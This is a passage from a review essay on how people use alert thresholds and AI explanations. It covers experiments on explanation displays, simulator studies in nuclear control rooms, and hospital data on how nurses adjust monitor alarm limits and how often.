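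Arguments on both sides are still promising because they address a likely cause of over-agreement. An explanation that gives only arguments for the AI's answer gives the reader no reason to doubt it. People found these one-sided explanations the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a separate model had written them afterwards.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that the value of an explanation depends on the task. They gave people verbal logic questions from a US law-school admission test, with AI answers that were right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answers agreed with 62.5% of the right ones and corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones. When people also saw the model's explanations, those figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%, and their overall accuracy was 72.5%, compared with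 the AI's 60%.

This is the best evidence here that an explanation can help people catch errors, though each group had only 20 people. Explanations did not show this benefit on visual puzzles where people worked out the missing part of a pattern. In one experiment, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37% to 50%. Adding an explanation left accuracy at about 49% but made people more confident. In another, people who saw written explanations corrected only 16% of the AI's wrong answers, the lowest share of any group, although the differences between groups were not quite significant.

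The explanations may have worked better for verbal logic because the reader could check each step against the text of the question. Checking a written description of a pattern means going back to the picture and working out the relationships again, which is most of the original task. The bar charts in the vehicle experiments fall between the two in difficulty of checking, since a student can read them quickly but has to look at another part of the screen.

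All these AI systems were wrong far more often than most people would tolerate in an everyday tool. Half the exam answers and 40% of the answers to the logic questions were wrong. People who rarely see an error may check explanations less carefully, as the Australian students seem to have done when they knew the program was reliable.

Some interfaces let the user open the evidence behind an answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI system's verdicts on factual claims and let them click to read the two documents behind each verdict. Participants named the documents as their most useful source of information whether or not they also saw an explanation, but they used the documents less when there was an explanation. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, the evidence was on other websites, and people opened at least one link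 to it only 22% to 28% of the time.

Putting the evidence on the same screen makes checking easier, and other research suggests that the effort of checking matters. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites work in which people followed wrong advice less often when checking it was more worthwhile. Users still have to decide when to look at the evidence. Warren and colleagues found that people turned to the documents when an explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. This is sensible, but it doesn't protect them from a wrong explanation that reads well.

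## Test interfaces, simulators and trials with professional operators

Most experiments on explanation displays have used students. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 such experiments in safety-critical work. Twelve used people with no expertise in the job. Four used experts, but in two of those the experts were car drivers. Researchers need to test professionals on realistic systems to find out whether a setting helps a nurse or a plant operator.

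### What a test interface is for

A graphical test interface lets operators use an aid on events that the researchers already know about. It plays a scenario, such as an hour of readings from a patient whose oxygen starts to fall after 20 minutes, and runs the aid on those readings. The operator sees the alerts and can adjust the controls under study, such as a threshold slider. The software records the time of every alert, response and change of setting. Researchers can then compare each alert with what was happening in the scenario, and tell whether the aid missed an event or the operator ignored a correct alert.

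Evaluators could calculate the aid's hits and false alarms from the same readings without a screen. Using the screen may also show them that an alert appears behind another window, or that a mode called "human-approved" goes ahead when nobody answers, as in the naval design described earlier.

Researchers can rerun a recording with a different threshold, but they review a simulator run as it happened because the operator's responses change what happens next. At the Halden laboratory in Norway, which has full-scale simulators of nuclear control rooms, IFE (2022) combines replays with assessments by experts in plant operation.

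### One evaluation from scenario to analysis

*Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues, 2018) tested two alarm settings with 10 nurses and 20 nursing assistants in a simulated recovery unit with three mannequins. A device sent simulated oxygen readings for one mannequin to a real monitor, and the other two kept participants busy. Participants had to phone the pharmacy, enter a blood result, give pain medicine and take a call about a new patient. Alarms appeared at programmed times and stopped after 75 seconds. The researchers watched through a one-way mirror.

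Fifteen people used the default setting and 15 used one modified to suit the patient's condition.

| | Default setting | Modified setting |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms presented | 18 | 11 |
| Alarms that needed action | 8 | 8 |
| Share of alarms answered | 69% | 87% |
| Share of answers that were wrong | 9.5% | 2.6% |
| Workload score | 57.6 | 52.4 |
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 2.5 | 4.3 |

The modified setting did better on every measure, but the scenario made this likely. The setting removed only alarms that needed no action, so it could not cause a missed emergency. A nurse who raises a threshold in practice could miss one. A fuller test would include events whose alarms the higher threshold delays or silences.

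The response rates are also hard to interpret. People with the default setting answered about 12 alarms each, and people with the modified setting answered nine or ten. If the default group answered all eight important alarms and about four of the other ten, their response rate would have been 69% even though they missed no important alarms. Separate response rates for important and unimportant alarms would show whether this happened. The drop in errors, from just over one wrong answer per person to about one for every four people, is more convincing.

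The researchers ran each setting in a different week, so other changes between the weeks could have affected the results. They also recorded whether participants finished their other tasks but did not analyse this, so participants may have handled alarms better while giving the other patients worse care.

### Separating the choice from the setting

Shanmugham and colleagues assigned the settings, so their results can't show what happens when carers choose their own. Adding a group that chooses would not be enough to explain any improvement, because its members might have picked a better threshold, or choosing might have made them more attentive. Wiczorek and Zirk's security experiment left this question open.

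A yoked control group can separate the effect of choosing settings from the effect of the settings themselves. Each member works through the same scenario as a partner who chose their own settings, and the interface applies the partner's settings at the same moments. *Attentional bias modification in depression through gaze contingencies and regulatory control*, a plan for a study of attention training, includes this kind of control. In the training group, each trial ends once the person has looked at a target, such as a happy face, for long enough. The control group gets the same viewing time, but their gaze doesn't affect when a trial ends.

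When testing an adjustable alert, researchers should give a third group a recommended setting calculated in advance. The results in this table are invented and use the same kind of weighted cost as the earlier monitor examples.

| Group | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Chooses its own settings | 240 |
| Gets a partner's settings | 260 |
| Gets the recommended setting | 225 |

The difference between the choosers and their partners measures the effect of choosing, which here lowers the cost by 20. The difference between the partners and the recommended group measures the effect of using the chosen settings instead of the recommended ones, which here raises the cost by 35. Overall, giving people control raises the cost by 15. A designer who compared only the choosers with the recommended group might conclude that choice had no value. Comparing all three groups shows that choosing itself helped,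 which is a reason to try a recommended setting that people can change.

The matched group should see each change of setting as it happens, because otherwise the comparison also measures the effect of surprise. A threshold may also suit the person who chose it better than it suits their partner, for example because they differ in skill. To estimate this effect, researchers could bring the choosers back for a new, equally difficult scenario and impose their own earlier settings on them. None of the threshold experiments described earlier had all three groups.

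### From desktop tasks to control rooms

Desktop simulations are the cheapest test beds. NASA's Multi-Attribute Task Battery combines the four cockpit tasks that the Army aviators did in Vogl and colleagues' experiment. In cabin-air simulations, the participant keeps a spacecraft's oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits while an aid helps diagnose faults. People can learn these tasks in hours, so researchers can test many participants.

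Events in desktop tasks usually come much faster than in real work. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* tested muting an alarm if the person had just looked at the relevant reading. Each trial lasted 70 seconds and contained exactly one alarm, or about 51 an hour. Participants could learn to expect an alarm in every trial and to relax once it had come.

Other test beds simulate one job in more detail. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* (2005) describes a control station for several uncrewed aircraft, with multiple levels of autonomy for each of four tasks: allocation, route planning, image analysis and weapon control. With a station like this, researchers can change the level for one task while keeping the others fixed.

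IMPACT, a prototype from a project led by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, lets an operator direct air, ground and sea vehicles by calling plays. In *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017) evaluated it in a base-defence task and concluded that it supported effective management of a dozen simulated vehicles. The prototype also assigns vehicles, plans routes and recommends actions, so its overall success doesn't show how much the plays contributed or whether operators benefited from being able to adjust them. Researchers could test the benefit of adjustment by giving some operators fixed plays and keeping everything else the same.

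*Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* tested 16 nurses in teams of four in a simulated 20-bed hospital unit, where each nurse cared for five patients. Every nurse worked once with a smartwatch that helped to prioritise alarms and once without it. Half the teams started with the watch, so that practice would not favour either condition. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* used the same precaution in a mine-detection task, where one block had an aid with many false alarms and another had an aid with few.

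Nuclear simulators range from compact programs to replicas of a control room. *Biosignal-Based Attention Monitoring to Support Nuclear Operator Safety-Relevant Tasks* used a compact one that can produce 53 malfunctions. A full-scope simulator models the whole plant and lets a crew work together as they would on shift. After three initial experiments in its research programme, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, brought in formerly licensed operators to check the findings on a full-scope simulator and a smaller digital one. This order saves money because researchers can rule out poor designs before involving scarce professionals.

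### What the measures miss

Accuracy can mislead because it depends on the mix of events in the scenario. If 5% of readings come from patients in trouble, a monitor that never sounds is 95% accurate. Researchers should report misses and false alarms separately, and weight each by its seriousness if they know it.

An alarm that stops after 75 seconds without a response has no response time, so the average excludes it. A setting that leads people to answer only the easy alarms could therefore appear to make them faster. People may also respond faster because they have stopped checking.

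The usual workload questionnaire is NASA's Task Load Index, in which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. The total score alone does not show which rating changed. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an experiment in which a fuller display increased the workload score, mainly because participants rated physical demand higher. The researchers thought participants had counted the extra reading as physical work.

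Situation awareness is harder to measure because people may not know what they have missed. Researchers can pause the simulation and ask questions with known answers, or they can ask people to rate their own awareness. In one experiment in the review, the questions showed a benefit from transparency but the ratings did not. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the ratings may measure confidence rather than awareness.

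Usability ratings show whether people like a control and can work it, but the forecasting and email studies found that people can like a control that doesn't improve their results. Results alone can also mislead, because a short trial contains few serious events and an operator may handle them well by luck. *Taxonomy of A Decision Support System for Adaptive Experimental Design* (Gregory, Al-Hussaini and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes evaluations of the final decision from evaluations of the process behind it. For an adjustable alert, evaluating the process includes assessing whether the operator checked the evidence before responding and had a sound reason for changing the threshold.

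### Transparency in a nuclear control room

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested explanation displays with licensed crews in three full-scope simulator experiments. In two of them, the automation consisted of many small devices, such as temperature controllers and interlocks that block unsafe actions. The transparent version showed each device's activity beside the component it affected and had extra displays for closer monitoring. One of these experiments also tested verbal messages about the automation's activity.

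In the third experiment, one program took over the plant's procedures during a cold start-up. Its displays showed the current step, past and planned actions, and any alerts. The table gives the transparency effects that van de Merwe and colleagues report.

| Measure | Many small devices (two experiments) | One program running the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Response to faults | Faster | No clear benefit |
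| Noticing deviations, such as alarms | Better | Worse |
| Completing the task | Better | No difference |
| Workload | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | Better in one experiment only | No difference |

Awareness improved only when the verbal messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers should be cautious about assuming that transparency also helps with automation that acts like an agent. But in the third experiment, unlike in the others, the program did more of the work, the crew mainly supervised it, and the explanation was on separate displays. Crews may have noticed fewer deviations because they were watching the program's displays instead of the plant's. They also checked system information less often.

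The automation itself may also have caused the poorer detection, whatever the displays showed. In slides reproduced in Johnsen's *Visualisering og grensesnitt* (2011), Jamieson compared runs with and without the program on what appears to be the same system, and detection was worse with the program. Operators liked the design, and the displays increased their trust in the automation, so a designer who relied on these ratings would have missed the problem. The operators also wanted more control over the program and were unsure what it would do after it paused.

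"More transparency" is also hard to turn into a specific design. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, reviewed tests of the three-level scheme of goals, reasons and predictions. They found uneven effects on performance and trust, and mostly weak effects on workload. Research teams also put different information at the same level, so two experiments on "level 2" might have tested different things.

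### Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

Researchers call the trade-off between routine performance and recovery from failures the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalysed four nuclear simulator studies to see whether the effect appeared.

Two of these were controlled experiments on software that helps operators follow written procedures. The first used a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF. Automation made routine work more efficient but had no detectable effect on failure handling, awareness or workload. Most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, although a summary table in the same slides lists them as licensed. They worked alone and didn't have to use the software. If each person tried every version, the reported statistics imply only about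 six participants.

The other experiment, at Halden, compared manual procedures with three degrees of automation. Operators' situation awareness rose with more automation, contrary to the prediction (p = 0.05). But they also reported more difficulty with the procedures when more of the work was automated, which is consistent with the effect, and the statistical evidence for this was stronger (p below 0.01).

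Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA means degree of automation) that the Halden experiment could not test the prediction. A valve in the plant failed while the software kept working, and working software may well help people deal with a broken valve. In the awareness test, operators judged which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Jamieson and Skraaning had defended this test because it responded to changes in the scenario, but that doesn't show that it measures knowledge of current values.

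Wickens and colleagues also objected to the small number of crews, eight in each condition. By a standard calculation, comparing two versions with eight crews would reliably detect only differences of at least about 1.2 standard deviations. They pointed out that the experiment had no measure of routine performance. Yet Jamieson and Skraaning's earlier comparison of studies had scored routine performance in what appears to be this experiment as zero, as if the experiment had measured it and found no effect.

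The Halden results are therefore weak evidence against the lumberjack effect. A better test would have the aid give wrong instructions or stop working without warning, and would measure how the same crews performed before and after.

Jamieson and Skraaning also looked for signs that operators had lost track of a highly automated plant. During a 2009 experiment, an expert pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to be out of the loop. The researchers combined these records with performance data, videos and interviews, and classed 127 cases as in the loop and 17 as probably out of it. After experts examined those 17, the researchers concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent. The automation's design may have helped by alerting operators to problems, which automation that fails silently does not do. Jamieson wrote in 2011 that the system paused when it met a problem, held the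 plant steady and waited for the operator to tell it to continue.

In the remaining study, Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce experts' classification of six realistic scenarios by level of automation. They counted how often, and for how long, automatic devices were active, but could justify almost any classification depending on the formula they used. This raised doubts about the levels themselves. Someone testing an adjustable level of automation in a real plant should therefore specify which functions change instead of relying on a level number.

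### What simulators cannot reproduce

If a serious fault occurs once in every 200 hours of work, researchers would need about 6,000 hours of simulator time to observe 30 faults. So they make faults more frequent in the simulator, which changes the best setting. In the earlier monitor example, 5% of readings came from patients in trouble. If half the readings in a simulator session came from such patients, a nurse who adjusted the monitor perfectly for that session would choose a cut-off of −0.15, which would be worse on the ward than switching the monitor off.

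Simulator sessions are also too short to show how people get used to a setting. Judging by its timetable, Shanmugham and colleagues' scenario lasted little more than 20 minutes. Most of the participants had handled alarms for over five years, so they brought old habits to the session. It could show how they first responded to a quieter monitor, but not whether they would still respond promptly after six months.

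Mistakes also have less serious consequences in a simulator, where a nurse who silences the wrong alarm harms nobody and faces no investigation. On a ward, fear of blame might make the same nurse leave an over-sensitive default unchanged. But being watched by experts in the simulator could also discourage changes, so researchers can't assume that people adjust alerts more freely there.

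## Alarm settings in hospitals and other deployed monitoring systems

Hospital monitors store their alarms, so researchers can study how staff use real settings over weeks, which is not possible in a 20-minute simulation. When individual nurses and doctors adjust limits during ordinary work, they often do so late and by small amounts. Teams that review alarm data and reset the limits for a whole ward have greatly reduced the number of alarms, but few have checked whether the quieter monitors failed to sound for patients who were getting worse.

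Most of this research aims to reduce alarm fatigue, in which people respond more slowly or weakly to alarms after exposure to many that needed no action. Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026), in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, cite estimates that 72% to 99% of alarms from patient monitors need no action. Jämsä, Uutela and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, note that nobody has established how strongly fatigue depends on the number of alarms, and that researchers don't agree on how to measure it. A response rate alone can't show whether a nurse who ignored an alarm was fatigued, busy with another patient, or right that it was false.

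### Heart-rate limits in five intensive-care units

*Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* (Fidler, Pelter and colleagues, 2017) analysed a month of alarms from five adult units with 77 beds at a university hospital in San Francisco. By default, the monitors sounded an alarm when a patient's heart rate went below 50 or above 130 beats per minute. Of 461 patients, 337 had heart-rate alarms, 23,624 in total. About two thirds of the alarms were for a high rate.

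Staff changed the limits for 51% of the 337 patients. The first change came after a median of 8 alarms and 17.9 hours, although the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses recommends customising alarms within an hour of taking over a patient's care. The median change raised the upper limit by 5 beats and lowered the lower limit by 1. The median alarm rate was 0.46 an hour before the first change and 0.65 after it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

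One patient had two alarms in five minutes, and someone lowered the heart rate limit from 50 to 48 beats per minute. The patient's heart rate then kept dipping slightly below 48, causing 41 more alarms in the next 2.6 hours.

Staff mostly adjusted limits for the patients with the most alarms:

| Median | Limits changed (172 patients) | Limits not changed (165 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in intensive care | 3.7 days | 1 day |
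| Heart-rate alarms per patient | 64 | 4 |
| Heart-rate alarms per patient per day | 15.2 | 3.0 |

For a patient who has four alarms in a one-day stay, adjusting the default limits may not be worth a nurse's time. The finding that limits stayed the same for 49% of patients is therefore weak evidence of neglect.

The data also make adjustment look less effective than it was. The researchers could see a limit only when an alarm occurred, so if a nurse raised a limit and the patient had no more heart-rate alarms, the database would show no change. The comparison of alarm rates therefore includes only changes followed by at least one more alarm, and the most successful changes were the most likely to be missing. Another 124 patients had no heart-rate alarms, and some of them may have had well-chosen limits from the start. Many adjustments failed, but the study can't show that adjustment usually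 fails.

### Why the changes were late and small

When a new patient takes over a bed in these units, the monitor returns to the default limits. This keeps the previous patient's limits from carrying over, but staff must tailor the limits again after every admission. Adjustments peaked around 7 am and 7 pm, when nurses change shift and are supposed to review the settings under hospital policy. A patient admitted in mid-morning might therefore wait until evening for tailored limits. Fidler and colleagues suggest including limits suited to the diagnosis in the doctor's admission orders. This could often put better limits in place before the first alarm, which came after a median of 3.7 hours in patients whose limits staff later changed.

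Responsibility for setting alarms may also have been unclear. Fidler and colleagues say that the job could belong to nurses, doctors or both. On the German ward that Mosch and colleagues observed, senior physicians passed decisions about limits to junior ones, who passed them to nurses to enter. The person who hears an alarm most often may therefore have to find someone else before changing it.

Ron, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, tested letting nurses set alarm limits in two intensive-care units at an Israeli hospital. Doctors had previously set the limits, and nurses could adjust them only within narrow ranges. For the change, the hospital trained the nurses and advised them to consult a doctor about complex or unstable patients. Pairs of nursing students watched how staff responded to monitor alarms before and after the change. They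 counted any visible reaction as a response, including a glance at the monitor.

In the children's unit, the response rate went from 65% to 69%, and in the adult unit it stayed at 50%, but 90% of nurses in the children's unit and 75% in the adult unit reported more confidence in setting limits. The researchers had planned to include enough alarms to detect a rise of ten percentage points, so they could have missed a smaller one. The response rate also doesn't measure whether the new limits suited the patients better. Authority may be necessary to tailor limits well, but this study gives little evidence that it is enough.

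The small size of the changes resembles the laboratory finding that people move a threshold in the right direction but not far enough. Staff in San Francisco probably had room to raise the upper limit further. In about 85% of high-rate alarms, the recorded heart rate was no more than 150, so an upper limit of 150 might have prevented many of these alarms, though not all, because some of the heart rates may have kept rising after the alarm started.

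There is less room to adjust the lower heart-rate limit. Balzer, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2023), in *Staff perspectives on the influence of patient characteristics on alarm management*, asked intensive-care staff when they would want an urgent alert for patients with six different conditions. The median answer for a low heart rate was 45 or 50 beats per minute for all six conditions, though the questionnaire offered no option above 50. A nurse who lowers the limit by only a few beats may therefore be making a reasonable clinical judgement, even if the change does little to reduce alarms.

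Changing the type of alarm might work better than changing the limit. A monitor with a lower limit of 50 sounds when the rate slips from 51 to 49, which rarely matters, but does not sound when it suddenly falls from 90 to 51, which probably does matter. Fidler and colleagues suggest alarms that respond to trends, or alarms with several levels, with one beep below 50, two below 43 and continuous beeping below 35.

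They also describe a patient with an irregular heartbeat and a resting rate of 130 to 140. An upper limit of 150 would prevent many needless alarms and still detect a worsening condition. Good tailoring can also add an alarm. Raising the lower limit to 100 would make the monitor sound when treatment had brought the rate down.

Nurses also had little to gain from adjusting these limits. Heart-rate alarms made up only about 6% of the 381,560 audible alarms in the five units that month, and many of the others used the same two beeps.

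### What staff say and what the monitors record

Staff generally support tailoring alarm limits to the patient. Balzer and colleagues invited 253 nurses and doctors from two surgical intensive-care units in Germany to complete a questionnaire, and 73 (29%) did so. Respondents generally agreed that the reason for admission should influence the limits for heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation, exhaled carbon dioxide and temperature, and that age, existing illnesses and medication should also influence those for heart rate and blood pressure. People who cared about alarms may have been more likely to respond. The questions were also about what should influence the limits, which may differ from what staff do on a busy shift.

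*Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management*, based on interviews with 15 nurses in Taipei, reports two uses of adjustable alarm limits. One was widening the limits for stable patients. The other came from a nurse who described resetting a limit that kept causing alarms, then treating further alarms outside the new range as a sign of trouble. The second use gives a rough test of the patient's condition, but only after the alarms have become a nuisance.

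Records from operating theatres show much less tailoring. Jämsä and colleagues collected four weeks of alarms from eight monitors in a Helsinki women's hospital, covering 562 patients. Anaesthetists and nurses could change the limits, yet the limit differed from the preset in only 35 of 1,873 alarms about a patient's condition, or 1.9%. Operations averaged about an hour and a half, so there was less time to benefit from tailoring than in intensive care. Like the American records, these don't capture well-chosen limits that prevent every alarm.

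The interviews and records come from different hospitals, so they can't show that staff exaggerate. A nurse can accurately report widening limits for some patients even if most patients on the ward keep the default. The German interviews are also consistent with the American records, since staff told Mosch and colleagues that they usually reconsidered limits after a new test result or diagnosis, or when an alarm was disturbing and obviously unnecessary. Logging every limit change as well as every alarm would test what staff say much better.

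If few people change the limits, whoever chooses the preset largely determines the alert threshold. In two of the Helsinki theatres, used mostly for caesarean sections, the monitors had an optional preset designed for heart patients. It added 382 alarms about the heart's electrical signal, or 17% of all alarms in those rooms, and 92% of them lasted less than ten seconds. Correcting that preset would probably have prevented more alarms than many bedside adjustments.

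Many alarms don't depend on a limit, so widening it would not reduce them. In Helsinki, 71.5% of alarms were technical, often because a sensor had come off. Staff can reduce these by preparing the skin and replacing electrodes regularly.

### Measured reductions

Ferreira and colleagues reviewed nine studies of alarm management published between 2021 and 2025. In the clearest result for changed limits, Clemenson and Tellson adjusted heart-rate and breathing-rate limits by about 15% in a children's unit, and alarms that needed no action fell by up to 43%. Another study in the review found more alarms after staff tailored the limits. A very sick patient may need tighter limits, so the increase isn't necessarily a failure.

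Several projects combined new alarm limits with training or better electrode care, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the limits. Ferreira and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of alarm-management projects that found only a small effect on the number of alarms. Hospitals are more likely to publish projects that worked, so another ward should probably expect less improvement than the successful examples show.

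Some of the largest reductions in alarms come from general wards, where nurses traditionally measure vital signs every few hours. Wearable sensors now allow continuous monitoring, but limits that suit intensive care can produce far too many alarms for a ward's smaller staff. *Discrepancies between Promised and Actual AI Capabilities* (Aagaard, Aasvang and Meyhoff, 2024) describes a project on a ward for neurological and neurosurgical patients. The team aimed for two alarms per patient per day. They adjusted the limits and delays over four rounds, using staff feedback, and the rate was 2.3 by the last round.

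*The impact of wearable continuous vital sign monitoring on deterioration detection*, a review of ward monitoring, describes alarm limits that were very loose by intensive-care standards. The oxygen limit was 85%, with a 90-second delay, and the breathing limits were 4 and 35 breaths a minute, with a two-minute delay. With such settings, the warning comes later when a change is serious.

The same review reports that alarms fell from 11.41 to 2.01 per patient per day in one project. The team examined the alarm data every few days and asked clinical managers whether wider limits would still be useful for detecting deterioration. In a trial by Downey and colleagues, a clinician visited the wards daily to check false alarms and adjust the limits or delays. Two patients still left the trial because of too many false alarms.

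These teams had advantages over the individual nurses in San Francisco. They could see the alarm rate for the whole ward, set a target and try again if the first change was too small. However, none of these projects compared a team's adjustments with those of individual nurses on the same ward, so part of the difference may come from the wards.

A hospital can set alarm limits centrally and still let staff use their judgement to adjust them. In *Surveillance of high-risk early postsurgical patients for real-time detection of complications*, a randomised trial of wireless monitoring, nurses could adjust alarm settings when a patient's vital signs had been abnormal for a long time and an evaluation had found no complication. Requiring the evaluation first means the nurse has to consider whether the patient is deteriorating before reducing the alarms.

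### Simulated reductions

Other studies only forecast a reduction, by applying different limits to stored data. The table separates these forecasts from reductions that hospitals measured after changing their settings.

| Source | Change | Effect on alarms | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemenson and Tellson, in Ferreira and colleagues | Heart and breathing limits adjusted by about 15% | Up to 43% fewer that needed no action | Measured |
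| Ward monitoring project, in *The impact of wearable continuous vital sign monitoring on deterioration detection* | Repeated review of alarm data and limits | From 11.41 to 2.01 per patient per day | Measured |
| Ward patients, in Aagaard and colleagues | False readings removed and a minimum duration added | From a median of 137 to 19 per patient per day | Simulated |
| Operating theatres, in Jämsä and colleagues | Looser limits and a further 10-second delay | 55% fewer for oxygen, 72% for blood pressure, 97% for slow heart rate | Simulated |

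Jämsä and colleagues call their figures hypothetical maximums. Their forecast for oxygen assumes that lowering the limit from 90% to 88% would prevent every alarm with a recorded value above 88%. But a patient's saturation may be 89% when the alarm starts and fall below the new limit a few seconds later, in which case the change would only delay the alarm.

Clinicians might also reject the limits that produce fewer alarms. Jämsä and colleagues cite a survey in which anaesthetists, on average, considered 86 a reasonable lower limit for blood pressure and 48 for heart rate. The hospital's limits were already lower, at 80 and 40, and the simulation reduced them further to 75 and 35.

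A Dutch study shows how a forecast can make a risky change seem to have almost no downside. *Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency* (van Steenkiste, Lupgens and colleagues, 2025) analysed a year of home blood-pressure monitoring for 174 patients of a Rotterdam hospital. Patients took their own readings and sent them through an app. The system handled most alerts automatically, often with a message to the patient, and nurses handled the remaining 3,646.

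Just 25 patients triggered 61% of the nurses' alerts about single readings. Staff reviewed these patients and found that new alert limits would suit only three. Another three needed better instructions for taking measurements, and seven left the programme because they lacked the digital skills or couldn't keep to the schedule. Limits were therefore only one cause of frequent alerts, though changing them for those three patients would have prevented 265 alerts.

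van Steenkiste and colleagues then simulated new limits for everyone. Raising the diastolic limit from 105 to 110 would have removed 47% of diastolic alerts, and raising the systolic limit from 170 to 180 would have removed 54% of systolic ones. The share of alerts that led to a clinical action, such as a phone call or a change of treatment, would have risen from 29% to 33% for diastolic alerts and to 32% for systolic ones. The researchers describe the clinical implications as limited.

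A small change in the share doesn't support that conclusion, because the total number of alerts would have halved. The table applies the study's percentages to the alerts that would have remained, and its estimates of saved time do the same.

| | Diastolic | Systolic |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts at the current limit | 1,023 | 873 |
| Of these, led to a clinical action | 297 | 253 |
| Alerts at the higher limit | 542 | 402 |
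| Of these, would lead to a clinical action | about 179 | about 129 |

About 240 of the 550 alerts that led to a clinical action (44%) would therefore have disappeared. This is hard to see in the study's results table, because its counts for the new limits add up to the number of alerts removed, not the number left. Part of the projected saving of about 100 hours of nurses' time comes from not taking the clinical actions those alerts had prompted.

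The loss may be less serious than it sounds. Other alerts respond to a series of high readings, so nurses would have noticed some of these patients anyway. Across the programme, only about a third of clinical actions changed a patient's treatment. But the simulation can't show which actions mattered, and the programme was using the original limits when it recorded no emergency admissions or major cardiovascular events.

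### Looking for missed deterioration

Ferreira and colleagues found that studies of alarm management rarely measured what happened to patients. Most counted alarms or asked staff about fatigue and skills. A hospital could do well on all of these measures by setting its alarm limits too wide.

*Evaluation of a wireless, portable, wearable multi-parameter vital signs monitor* (2018) compared patient outcomes on the neurological ward during five months of continuous monitoring with those from the five months before. Calls to the hospital's emergency team fell from 189 to 158 per 1,000 discharges, a statistically significant drop. Transfers to intensive care fell from 53 to 40 per 1,000, and unplanned deaths also fell, but neither change was significant. Similar units in the hospital showed no such changes.

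This is reassuring about the system as a whole, because missed emergencies would probably have led to more transfers or deaths. However, the earlier period had only routine checks by nurses, so the comparison suggests only that continuous monitoring with loose limits was no worse than those checks. It can't show how many patients tighter limits would have helped. To find out, a hospital that loosens its limits could keep recording what the old ones would have flagged and have clinicians examine a sample of the silenced cases.

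Better simulations count alarms and also compare them with patients' outcomes. *Adaptive threshold-based alarm strategies for continuous vital signs monitoring* tested a manufacturer's alarm rule against adverse events on hospital wards, then tried six alternatives on the same data. By contrast, *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization* chose possible limits from the distribution of patients' readings, on the assumption that adverse events are rare. This method controls the number of alarms, but unusual readings aren't always dangerous.

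No alarm limit will work well if the reading does little to distinguish patients who will have a serious adverse event from those who won't. Aagaard and colleagues describe two studies, one of surgical and one of medical ward patients, that looked for a link between abnormal vital signs and subsequent serious adverse events. Except for slow breathing in medical patients, neither the number nor the total duration of abnormal readings was significantly associated with these events. Another study, however, found that patients who went on to have heart-muscle damage had spent longer with low oxygen.

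### Replacing alerts with a ranked list

*An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes how Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, dealt with its threshold problem by changing the form of its display. Delphi collects public-health figures such as cases, hospital admissions and deaths from across the United States. Its reviewers look for outbreaks and data errors among up to 5 million data points a day.

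The group first tried alerts for values far from their recent average, measured in standard deviations. This produced tens of thousands of alerts a day, a likely result with so many data points. If the data followed a bell curve, an alert at three standard deviations would flag about 13,500 of 5 million points on a day when nothing unusual happened.

Reviewers also couldn't tell whether a dull set of alerts meant a calm day or badly set thresholds. The data changed so often that the thresholds needed constant adjustment, but the alerts didn't show when to adjust them. Reviewers gave up on the alerts and searched charts by hand, guided partly by what they had heard on the news. As a result, they missed important events, especially in smaller regions.

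Joshi and colleagues replaced the alerts with a list ranked by how far each data point departs from what the system expects. Reviewers start at the top and stop when the remaining items no longer seem worth their time. They first tried a basic version of the list for 30 weeks, then built a full interface and added filters, a map and summary of recent scores, and a history of how each score had changed. They registered their measures in advance and tested these additions one after another over three months.

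Reviewers using the full system recorded events 54 times as fast as when they searched by hand, with up to 49 in a session compared with one or two by hand. They were also about five times as fast as with the basic list, although the paper's conclusion gives the figure as six. The list alone was roughly ten times as fast as searching by hand, so the ranking and the interface both seem to have contributed.

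The reviewers had already abandoned alerts, so the figure of 54 doesn't compare a ranked list with well-tuned alerts. Only three people did the reviewing, and the stages of the test took place in different weeks, when the number of real events may have differed. Most importantly, Joshi and colleagues counted the events that reviewers recorded, without an independent list of those they should have found. The study therefore gives good evidence that reviewers worked faster, but much less evidence about what they missed.

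A ranked list still has a threshold, which the reviewer sets each day by deciding where to stop, and a tired reviewer may stop too soon. The order alone doesn't show whether a day is calm, because something is always at the top. Reviewers also need scores that mean the same thing from one day to the next. Still, a reviewer who is unsure can look further down the list, whereas a person waiting for alerts can't see what fell just below the threshold.

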